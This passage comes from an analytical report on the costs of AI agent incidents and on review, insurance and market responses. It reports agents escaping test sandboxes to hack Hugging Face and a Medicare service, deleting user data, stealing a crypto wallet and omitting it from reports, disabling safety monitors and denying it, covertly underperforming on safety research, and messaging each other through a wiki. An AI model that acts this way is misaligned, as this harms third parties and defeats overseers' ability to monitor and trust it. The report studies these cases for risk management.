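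Axios reported a far larger number in September. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total could still grow. The episodes included both failed and successful attempts, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Some came from tests in which a company was trying to make its model misbehave.

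Mills also reports that Anthropic and other companies each carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. The numbers of episodes and runs are too imprecise to give a useful rate, since 20,000 episodes in 900,000 runs would be about 2 per cent and 90,000 in 200,000 would be 45 per cent. Some of the episodes also happened in real use, whereas the runs are all tests. But with this many runs, even a low rate can produce a large count. In one adversarial experiment, where the task was impossible without escaping the test environment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, 670,000 runs would produce about 10,000 attempts.

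Any single total also combines very different events. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* compares three cases at American federal agencies. OpenAI's agents read public information on Securities and Exchange Commission websites. They also used login details found online to fetch Census Bureau data that was public anyway. According to the research group Transluce, an agent that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. A regulator would learn very little about the damage from a count of three incidents, and no one has established that they caused any.

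### What the main cases did

The typical loss for deployers is deleted data. The best-known examples are the databases of PocketOS and of Replit's customer. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the chartered accountants' body ICAEW, describes others. In December 2025 an agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity reportedly deleted everything on the drive of a Greek photographer who had wanted help sorting his files. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting and then had to switch off her computer to stop it deleting her emails. The agent had lost the instruction because the inbox was so large.

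Companies can also lose time. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, disrupted a tool for analysing cloud costs for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames a misconfigured role and says any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was larger in scale. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and looked for answers on other companies' systems. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says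 its products and its customers' data were unaffected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called this the most severe case the company has seen.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was looking up what the Australian government spends on medicines for skin conditions. When the normal route failed, it found a weakness in the Medicare statistics service and used it to reach internal files. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the files included no individual patient records, so the known harm is small. The breach matters more as a sign of how agents behave, because the task was ordinary research that had nothing to do with hacking.

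In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites, a loss of privacy that restoring a backup can't reliably undo. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* gives the number as 53 and says the images came from people who had not opted out of having their data used for training.

By mid-October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public page, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). It labelled two of the four newest as critical. In one of these, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI also reported two cases from its own coding work, described in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. On 3 October an agent told not to send messages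 on the workplace chat app took this as permission to turn off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

The incident OpenAI disclosed on 18 November caused no damage. According to Hindustan Times, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

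### Incidents that nobody noticed

The cases at OpenAI suggest that misbehaviour can go unnoticed for weeks or months. All four cases added in October dated from June, and Forlini reports that the company did not know about three of them until August or September. Before the Hugging Face attack, agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since 12 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how far it went. The security alert that exposed all this came on 19 July, almost a week after the main intrusion.

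Agents can leave incidents out of their own reports. One OpenAI agent needed cryptocurrency to finish a programming task, found a wallet whose recovery phrase was public, and spent what was in it. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* notes that the agent's final report mentioned neither the wallet nor the payment. A deployer who read only that report would have recorded a successful task. The problem does not seem to be decreasing with newer models. OpenAI's safety document, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

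Automatic monitors also miss things. They did not flag GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research as misbehaviour, according to OpenAI statements in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. METR found that no agents had effectively removed monitoring, but that finding predates the two October cases in which agents removed it. Someone caught both, but a firm can no longer assume that its monitoring will be running when it is needed.

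OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but during the investigation OpenAI had made its monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. A fair test would use incidents the monitor's designers had never seen.

A standard way to estimate how many incidents reviewers miss is to have two teams search the same logs independently. Suppose one team finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents. Since it found 30, the total is probably near 60. The teams found 50 between them, so they missed about 10. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same well-hidden cases, as they probably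 would with deliberate deception. Another method is to plant known incidents and count how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its study of approval prompts.

The public sees only the incidents that a company both notices and reports. If a developer notices half of its incidents and publishes half of those, outsiders learn of a quarter. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and several weeks after the company discovered it. Its agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stayed quiet about this for weeks. OpenAI said that it had regarded the wiki case as similar to ones it had already shared, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Engadget,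 *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

Deployers are probably less able than developers to notice misbehaviour. ICAEW cites a Deloitte survey in which 85 per cent of corporations intended to deploy agents but only 21 per cent had mature policies for governing them. A company without such policies will notice when its database disappears, but may not notice when an agent reads files it had no reason to open.

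Better tests alone will not show how often agents misbehave in real work. Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that test prompts can be narrow or unrealistic, and that the model may recognise them as tests. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* summarises a later OpenAI article, from December 2026, on audits in which other AI agents look for bad behaviour. These audits can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs in real work, and their results depend on the auditors' methods and resources.

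### Testing incidents and deployment incidents

Many of the most serious cases happened during model training or testing, whereas most of the economic gain comes from models released to customers, including the tools behind the 10 to 50 per cent rise in programmers' finished work. Comparing the Hugging Face attack with that rise therefore weighs a harm from developing models against a benefit from using them.

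| Setting | Cases | Would a ban on external deployment have prevented them? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tests | Hugging Face, Medicare, the AISI runs, the cryptocurrency wallet | No, at least not directly |
| Internal deployment | Amazon's 13-hour disruption (if AI caused it), the two removed monitors | No |
| External deployment | PocketOS, Replit, the photographer's drive, Yue's inbox | Yes |

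OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that kept new models from customers would not have affected it. Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July and September. Hindustan Times reports that the company had mistakenly connected its models to the internet during security tests. One model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records, which harmed the business even though it had deployed no agents itself.

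A ban on external deployment might have had an indirect effect by giving companies one less reason to run hacking tests. OpenAI says it runs these tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. But a company that could not release its models would still want to know what they could do, and it might use them more heavily internally. Both removed monitors were on internal coding jobs.

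Released models also misbehaved in tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship before GPT-6 Astra, copied some private Hugging Face data into a public dataset. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during hacking tasks. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. A reduction of that size would take a rate of 20 per cent of runs, for example, to below 0.2 per cent.

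That is strong evidence that a test rate overstates the risk to customers. But it is a company's own measurement, on one kind of task, and "could fall" means the drop may have been smaller in some settings. A low rate can also still produce many incidents. At one incident in 100,000 tasks, a product that handles 10 million tasks a day would produce 100 incidents a day.

Task difficulty also seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. These made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. By that measure, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as the others to feature in the misbehaviour. Even without knowing the exact rate of misbehaviour, a deployer can use this finding by giving the agent tasks that it can finish and an acceptable way to give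 up.

Limits on external deployment would have been the most helpful to people like Crane and Yue. Their cases don't require a complete ban on it, because narrower access, such as letting an agent sort an inbox but not delete everything in it, would have prevented most of the damage while keeping much of the benefit.

To prevent the incidents in training and tests, developers need controls inside their own systems, such as isolation from the internet and monitoring that can stop a run. These controls can also fail. Tom's Hardware reports that on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of an agent getting around its network restrictions, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training of its most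 capable models afterwards.

### Losses in money

The sources put a monetary value on almost none of this damage. Even ICAEW's article for accountants gives no sum for the deleted database, the wiped drive or the 13-hour disruption. OpenAI says its response to the Hugging Face attack came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure and does not estimate what Hugging Face lost. The cryptocurrency loss is the easiest to value. It was worth nothing because the agent had spent test tokens, which developers use for practice.

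The lack of published figures is poor evidence that the losses are small. A company that has lost its customers' data has little reason to publish what the loss cost, and some of the harm, such as a guest's ruined holiday, is not recorded in any accounts. Insurers and courts may eventually produce better figures.

Until then, a deployer has to estimate *L* itself from what it would lose. Suppose the holiday-home company earns 3 million dollars a year in fees, spread evenly. A 30-hour outage, as long as the one at PocketOS, would cost it about 10,000 dollars in missed fees. The loss approaches 2 million only if the bookings are gone for good and the company has to compensate guests, rebuild its records and replace the landlords who leave. Most of *L* therefore depends on whether a backup survives where the agent cannot reach it.

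## When an agent is worth running for the firm that uses it

A backup that the agent cannot reach makes an incident cheaper. A firm can also have people check the agent's work to prevent some incidents. But checking costs money, so the agent's value depends partly on which actions the firm chooses to check.

### Which tasks to review

In this invented example, a company that sells bookkeeping software has an agent carry out 100,000 tasks a year in its clients' accounts, such as correcting an entry or merging two ledgers. The company gains 12 dollars per task compared with having an employee do it. Once in 50,000 tasks, the agent destroys a client's records, which costs the company 300,000 dollars in repairs and compensation.

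If nobody reviews the work, the agent brings in 1.2 million dollars a year and causes an average of two destructive incidents, which together cost 600,000 dollars. That leaves the company with 600,000 dollars. It would break even if incidents were twice as common, at one in every 25,000 tasks.

As a precaution, the company could have an employee review every task before the changes take effect. Suppose each review costs 8 dollars and reviewers prevent 90 per cent of the losses. The company then spends 800,000 dollars to avoid 540,000 dollars of losses, and its net benefit falls to 340,000 dollars.

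The firm can do much better by reviewing fewer tasks. Suppose 5 per cent of tasks include an action that nobody can undo, such as permanently deleting a ledger, and these tasks cause 90 per cent of the losses. Reviewing only these tasks costs 40,000 dollars and avoids 81 per cent of all losses (90 per cent of 90 per cent). The net benefit rises to 1,046,000 dollars.

| Arrangement | Gain | Cost of review | Remaining losses | Net benefit |
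|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $1,200,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Review of every task | $1,200,000 | $800,000 | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| Review of irreversible tasks only | $1,200,000 | $40,000 | $114,000 | $1,046,000 |
| Employees do the irreversible tasks | $1,140,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $1,080,000 |

Selective review works so well because a few tasks carry most of the risk. An unreviewed task with an irreversible action costs the company 108 dollars in expected losses, and an 8-dollar review prevents about 97 dollars of that. On any other task the expected loss is 63 cents, of which the same review prevents 57 cents. The company can therefore let the agent work alone where mistakes are easy to undo, but should supervise it closely where they are not.

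The last row of the table shows that each irreversible task still causes 10.80 dollars of expected losses even with review. Adding the 8 dollars for the review brings the total to 18.80 dollars, against a gain of 12 dollars. On these figures the company would be 6.80 dollars better off per task if it left such tasks to its employees, provided that the 12 dollars already allows for the employees' own mistakes. The agent would be worth using for them only if reviewers prevented more than about 96 per cent of the losses.

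*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on setting requirements for agents, proposes a similarly strict rule. It advises teams not to use an agent where actions are irreversible or high-stakes, where nobody can verify the outcome, or where a fixed workflow already performs adequately. The bookkeeping example supports this rule for the 5 per cent of tasks that are irreversible, but a firm that applied it to the whole job would lose the gain on the other 95 per cent.

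### Limits on selective review

Review is only useful if reviewers pay attention. If the bookkeeping company's reviewers prevented only 13.6 per cent of losses, the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's study, the company would lose about 118,000 dollars a year by reviewing every task. It would net 633,000 dollars by reviewing only the irreversible tasks, barely more than with no review. Reviewers would probably find it easier to pay attention under selective review, because they would check 20 tasks per working day instead of 400.

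*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, treats human attention as something to budget, like money and risk. A firm can waste attention by having an engineer do repetitive work that an agent could do safely, or by letting an agent fill the review queue with work that is hard to verify.

Giving agents more to do by themselves does not necessarily free up the reviewer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks some information can search for it or ask the person, and the best choice depends on how many searches have already failed. If the agent has more work it can do without the information, asking sooner can be best, which takes up more of the person's attention.

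The company also has to know which actions are irreversible. If it can't tell, it can only choose how many to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the expected cost per action as

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* is how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The cheapest share is *a*\* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), if that lies between 0 and 1. When the harm is about a third of the review cost, the firm should leave 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. When it is four fifths of the cost, the share drops to 8 per cent, and when it exceeds the cost, the firm should review everything.

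This formula treats all actions alike. The bookkeeping company's average task has an expected harm of 6 dollars, and a review costs 8 dollars. With *β* at 1.5, which roughly reproduces the paper's results, the company should review nearly 90% of its tasks. If it picked them at random, it would net about 370,000 dollars. Knowing which tasks are irreversible is therefore worth almost 700,000 dollars a year to the company.

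The assumption that 5 per cent of tasks are irreversible is hard to check. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, meaning single actions such as running a command, and judged that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. But a task usually takes several calls. If irreversible calls were spread at random, about 5 per cent of six-call tasks would contain one, and about 33 per cent of fifty-call tasks. Even if the company had to review a third of its tasks to avoid the same losses, it would net about 820,000 dollars. Anthropic's figure is uncertain too, because its own model classified the calls and had incomplete information about what customers had built around the agent.

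### Why the average can mislead

The bookkeeping company's unreviewed agent causes two incidents a year on average, but if incidents are independent, about one year in twenty has five or more. Five incidents cost 1.5 million dollars, which is more than the agent brings in.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, here the worst 5 per cent of years. For the unreviewed agent it is about 1.63 million dollars. Reviewing the irreversible tasks reduces it to about 650,000 dollars, assuming that review makes incidents rarer but no smaller.

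Two agents with the same average loss can have very different CVaRs. Suppose the agent never had a 300,000-dollar incident, but had a 2 per cent chance each year of erasing every client's records, at a cost of 30 million dollars. The expected loss would still be 600,000 dollars a year and the net benefit would be unchanged, but the CVaR would be 12 million dollars. If the company had reserves of 10 million dollars, the disaster would bankrupt it, and there would be about an 18 per cent chance of this happening within ten years. A bankrupt company cannot recover the loss in later good years. An investor with shares in hundreds of such companies might accept that risk, though the company's employees probably would not.

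A disaster of this kind is plausible because incidents are not independent. The agent uses the same model for every client, so if an update makes the model misread a common file format, the agent could damage hundreds of accounts in one night. The same fault could also affect other companies, because three model providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

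Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Data Environments* that higher average reliability will not affect adoption as long as catastrophic outcomes remain plausible. The benefits of automation build up gradually over many successes, whereas the loss from a deleted database is sudden and hard to reverse. They also cite prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices, which holds that people weigh losses much more heavily than equal gains. One memorable failure can therefore deter people more than its likelihood warrants.

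This claim is too strong if taken literally. If the bookkeeping company's agent became ten times as reliable, its expected losses would fall from 600,000 to 60,000 dollars. The chance of a bankrupting disaster over ten years would fall from 18 to 2 per cent, which would matter to any sensible owner. Firms have also given agents more authority while serious failures remained possible, as the surveys below show.

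The argument is more convincing as advice about what to fix. Better reliability makes the 30-million-dollar disaster less likely, but the company still would not survive it if it happened. If the company limited the agent to changing ten clients' records a night, the worst loss would be about 3 million dollars, which the company could survive. Ang and colleagues want computer systems to provide limits of this kind, including isolated copies where an agent can try out changes, a way to undo them, and rules on how it uses data.

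### Pricing each task

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for insuring agents that takes these rare losses into account. It prices each task rather than each model, because the same model can be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a bank. The price depends on the customer, the task and the trace, which is the record of the agent's actions.

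Their software first sorts the actions into types and scores how irreversible each one is, from 0 to 1. Reading a file scores 0, changing a file that has a version history scores 0.1, deleting something that can be restored scores 0.7, and permanent deletion scores 1. It multiplies this score by a weighted sum of four others: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, when the action comes in the task, and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. Because of the multiplication, an action that only reads data always scores zero. The software then combines the action scores, giving extra weight to the riskiest actions, and converts the result into a probability of loss. The premium is

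*P* = (1 + *θ*)E[*L*] + *λ*CVaR₉₅(*L*)

E[*L*] is the expected loss that the insurer would cover, and *θ* is a markup on it. The last term is a charge for the worst 5 per cent of cases, because the insurer needs money in reserve to pay for them.

In one worked example, an agent repairs how a program reads dates and then updates a live database. Only two of its ten actions change anything. The estimated probability of loss stays at about 5 or 6 per cent until the agent updates the database without a trial run, then rises to 23 per cent and ends at 22 per cent. With 29,200 dollars at stake, the expected loss is 6,453 dollars. Xu and colleagues set *θ* at 0.05 and *λ* at 0.3, estimate the CVaR at 18,327 dollars and add a 50-dollar fee, which gives a premium of 12,324 dollars.

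That CVaR looks too low. If the agent has a 22 per cent chance of losing 29,200 dollars, the worst 5 per cent of cases must cost at least 29,200 on average, which would put the premium at about 15,600 dollars. Either price is probably more than the repair is worth, so the customer would do better to reduce the risk than to insure it.

Under Xu and colleagues' rule, someone should intervene when the expected reduction in the claim at least equals the extra cost of intervening. In their software company example, they put the cost of a review at 80 dollars, so the review would pay for itself by removing little more than 1 per cent of the expected loss. A ban on dangerous tools is cruder, because an agent may use the same tool to delete either a test file or a live database.

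The premium formula also shows how much the bookkeeping company's choices matter. The table gives the premiums for the company's yearly losses, with the same *θ* and *λ* and no fee.

| Agent | Average yearly loss | CVaR | Premium | Left after premium and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $600,000 | $1.63 million | $1.12 million | $80,000 |
| Review of irreversible tasks only | $114,000 | $0.65 million | $0.31 million | $850,000 |
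| No review, 2% yearly chance of a $30 million loss | $600,000 | $12 million | $4.23 million | −$3.03 million |

Two of these agents have the same average loss, but one is barely worth insuring and the other costs far more to insure than it earns. Real premiums might have to be higher, because in simulations by Xu and colleagues, premiums with *λ* = 0.3 covered the insurer's claims and running costs only 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.8 per cent at *λ* = 1. At *λ* = 1, the bookkeeping company could not afford to insure its ordinary unreviewed agent, but selective review would still leave it about 395,000 dollars.

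### How strong the evidence for this method is

Xu and colleagues tested the intervention rule on 1,000 traces of real coding agents. It reduced the CVaR by 72 per cent, to 3,069 dollars, and sent 18.8 per cent of tasks to review. A fixed rule that flagged every deletion, database action and financial action sent 25.7 per cent to review and left a CVaR of 5,018 dollars. A panel of AI reviewers did about as well as the intervention rule but flagged 51.3 per cent of tasks. Charging accurate premiums without intervening did not reduce the CVaR, because a premium only changes who pays for a loss.

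The traces were real, but Xu and colleagues estimated the losses. They assigned asset values and review costs to different types of customer and based the size of losses on public incidents, because no history of insurance claims for agents exists yet. They then used these loss estimates both to choose which tasks to review and to calculate what intervention would have saved. The 72 per cent is therefore a projection from their model. They say their results can help rank policies but do not provide final insurance rates.

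An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels without changes, which suggests that the labels are reasonable but does not confirm the dollar amounts. The risk score is also a weak predictor. On 5,000 coding traces, it ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The method applies only to agents with a defined role and limited permissions, because an insurer has no comparable cases for pricing an agent that can do anything.

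### What insurers can take on

Many firms already have some cover for losses caused by agents without knowing it. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agent risk is "silent", meaning it comes from existing policies that don't mention AI or charge for it. Insurers are starting to exclude AI from these policies, so a firm that relies on its cyber policy to cover a database deleted by an agent may lose that cover at renewal.

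Trout and colleagues propose a market with explicit cover for agents, and think it could offer large firms billions of dollars of cover by 2030. They divide the work into eight parts:

- collecting data on incidents
- modelling catastrophes
- setting safety standards
- writing clear contracts
- assessing applicants
- setting prices
- monitoring customers
- handling claims

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but agents change too quickly for that, so the proposal relies more on testing each customer's system. Insurers would also reward customers for taking precautions. Trout and colleagues point to anaesthesia in the United States, where insurers pooled data on malpractice claims and cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted safer practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better technology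 may explain some of the fall.

Many contributors to the proposal work for insurers or brokers, who would profit from such a market, but they openly acknowledge its main weakness, which is that a fault in a shared model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurance pools separate risks so that everyone's premiums cover the losses of a few customers, which doesn't work if all the customers have losses at the same time.

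Xu and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a shared fault, and let *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ be the average claims per customer in a year without the fault and a year with it. As the insurer adds customers, the variance of the average claim falls towards *q*(1 − *q*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)² rather than zero. Suppose a shared fault has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year and would raise the average claim from 600,000 to 3 million dollars. However many customers the insurer has, the standard deviation of the average claim never falls below about 240,000 dollars. If the insurer holds noticeably less than 3 million dollars per customer, a shared fault will almost certainly bankrupt it.

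For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those caused by a failure at a model provider. The bookkeeping company could then insure against a single wiped ledger, but would still have to pay for the damage itself if a faulty update corrupted every client's records, the loss most likely to bankrupt it. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes costing less than 50 billion dollars. Above that, they expect almost no private cover and think governments would have to step in.

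### How firms limit their agents

Most large firms seem to manage the risk by giving agents simple work. Daher, Fersht and Biswas (2026) surveyed 505 large companies for *Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control*, a report produced with the IT services firm Infosys. Sixty per cent said even their most advanced agent did simple, rules-based work, such as sending a reminder or processing an invoice and passing it on for approval. Only 16 per cent had an agent that worked across the whole company, and 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

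When Daher and colleagues asked what kept people from delegating more of their own work, 47 per cent mentioned privacy and the tracking of their behaviour, more than the 40 per cent who mentioned errors that could affect customers, performance or compliance. Another 29 per cent worried about losing visibility or influence. At the company level, the most common obstacle was that data and infrastructure were not ready.

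PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesaler surveyed, 90 per cent of retailers and 85 per cent of construction firms let agents look things up but not take actions. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* describes a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives, in which 10 per cent let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval.

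Other surveys suggest that agents have much more autonomy. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of 1,754 business and government leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve important business decisions, and 21 per cent said agents could start financial transactions. In Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.

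The surveys differ partly because their questions differ. A firm whose agent issues refunds by a fixed rule could truthfully say that the agent does simple work and that it makes financial decisions. Companies also want to give AI more autonomy than they currently allow. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77 per cent hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval.

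It is also unclear whether firms are loosening or tightening their limits. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), 70 per cent of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they let AI do things that would have needed human approval a year earlier. But Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the proportion of firms that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. News of the Hugging Face attack may have contributed, but a change in who answered the survey could also explain part of the drop.

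A firm that limits agents to simple tasks can still leave them free to do irreversible damage, since deleting a ledger takes only one command. It may also give up useful work that it could easily check, such as drafting a complicated financial report, which may do no harm if someone reads it before it goes out. In *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026), Amit Verma, head of technology at the software company Neuron7.ai, describes a better approach, in which agents can take some actions directly, need confirmation for others, and have no access to the rest.

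In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, only a quarter named explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other control. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio thinks this is because firms find it hard to predict what a new agent will need and do not want to disrupt work that is going well. He says they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

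## Losses that fall on others, and pressure from competitors

So far the bookkeeping company has counted only its own losses, which are 300,000 dollars in repairs and compensation each time its agent destroys a client's records. Suppose each incident also costs other people 450,000 dollars, because suppliers and the client's staff are paid late, and nobody repays them. The table adds this external cost to the four arrangements, assuming that review prevents outsiders' losses as often as it prevents the company's own.

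| Arrangement | Net benefit to the company | External cost | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $600,000 | $900,000 | −$300,000 |
| Review of every task | $340,000 | $90,000 | $250,000 |
| Review of irreversible tasks only | $1,046,000 | $171,000 | $875,000 |
| Employees do the irreversible tasks | $1,080,000 | $90,000 | $990,000 |

Without review, the agent earns the company 600,000 dollars a year but leaves society 300,000 dollars worse off. If the company had to review either everything or nothing, it would review nothing, although society would be 550,000 dollars better off with full review.

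Selective review is better than no review for both the company and society, so the company doesn't need a regulator to make it review irreversible tasks. But their interests can still conflict over further precautions. Suppose the company already reviews these tasks and could halve the remaining losses with an extra backup system that costs 100,000 dollars a year. The system would save the company only 57,000 dollars a year, so the company wouldn't buy it. But it would also save outsiders 85,500 dollars a year, so society would be 42,500 dollars a year worse off without it.

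### Whether markets restrain agents

An agent that neglects its work costs its owner money, so competition might keep agents well behaved. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines this possibility with a mathematical model. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives Pinter's own views.

In the basic model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, *A*. The agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without writing the software the test was meant to check. The agent values both its firm's expected profit and the test score. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity.

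If the agent diverts anything, it does so until one more unit of capacity is worth the same to it in either use:

*m* × *γY*/*a* = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*)

The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work. *Y* is output, *γ* measures how strongly output depends on useful AI work, and *m* is the share of income the firm expects to keep after a possible disaster. The right side is the value to the agent of one more unit of diversion. *ψ* is the weight the agent gives to the score, and *b*₀ sets how quickly that value falls as diversion increases.

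Falling wages partly restrain diversion. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less AI work for people to build on, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which gives agents a reason to do more of it. This limits the fall in total output but does not prevent it.

Shared risk weakens the restraint. In the model, diversion raises the chance of a disaster that hits all firms, for example through systems they share. If total diversion is *X*, that chance is 1 − e^(−*ξX*), where *ξ* is how sensitive the risk is to diversion. A disaster destroys part of every firm's income but does not reduce the agent's test score. As a disaster becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to the agent compared with the score, so the agent diverts more, which raises the risk further.

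The same agents and technology can lead to two very different outcomes. An equilibrium here is a level of diversion that agents will choose if they all expect it. In one of Pinter's examples, agents divert about 3 per cent of capacity in one equilibrium and 87 per cent in another. By the formula above, the chance of a disaster is about 14 per cent in the first and 99 per cent in the second. A third equilibrium, at about 35 per cent, is unstable because a small error in what agents expect leads them further away from it. Pinter chose the example's numbers as an illustration, including a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of output.

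The model assumes that agents care about their firms' profits and respond to wages and to the chance of disaster, which is doubtful for current coding agents. If the assumption fails, prices no longer restrain firms, and the feedback from shared risk disappears. The externality remains in either case, because diversion at one firm still endangers the others.

### Too much capacity or too little

Pinter next lets owners decide how much capacity to install. Whether they install too much depends on the strength of the feedback from shared risk, *Γ*. If all agents expect total diversion to rise by one unit, the higher risk leads them to divert *Γ* more units. If agents already divert some capacity and *Γ* is below 1, firms in a one-sector economy install too much, and a small coordinated cut makes people better off.

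Owners install too much capacity because each treats wages and shared risk as fixed. When all owners expand together, wages rise, and useful AI work becomes less profitable at the margin. Agents then divert more, which makes a disaster more likely, and the higher risk encourages still more diversion. In Pinter's illustration, firms install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for society. The last bit of capacity costs 0.200 per unit but returns only 0.141 to society. This gap would disappear if owners could prevent all diversion.

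With two sectors, firms can install too little agent capacity. Suppose software agents divert about 61 per cent of their capacity and device makers' agents divert 0.25 per cent, the figures in Pinter's two-sector numerical example. If device makers install more capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which draws software agents back to useful work. Total diversion falls, so society would gain if device makers installed more capacity than they would choose to. This result no longer holds if buyers can easily replace one product with the other.

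Finding out which case is realistic would require measuring how agents behave. Pinter instead asked four language models, three times each, to estimate key numbers for an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms. The models' central estimates imply that agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity, that the yearly chance of a common disaster is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent, and that only the low-diversion equilibrium exists.

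This is very weak evidence. Low diversion was largely an assumption in the language models' answers, and the calculation added little to it. The twelve answers came from four models that probably learned from much the same text, so they are not twelve independent estimates. Pinter also set several other values without asking the models and could not verify exactly which versions produced the answers. Two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied imply a chance of disaster of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and proposes using data on how much capacity agents actually divert.

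### Why developers race

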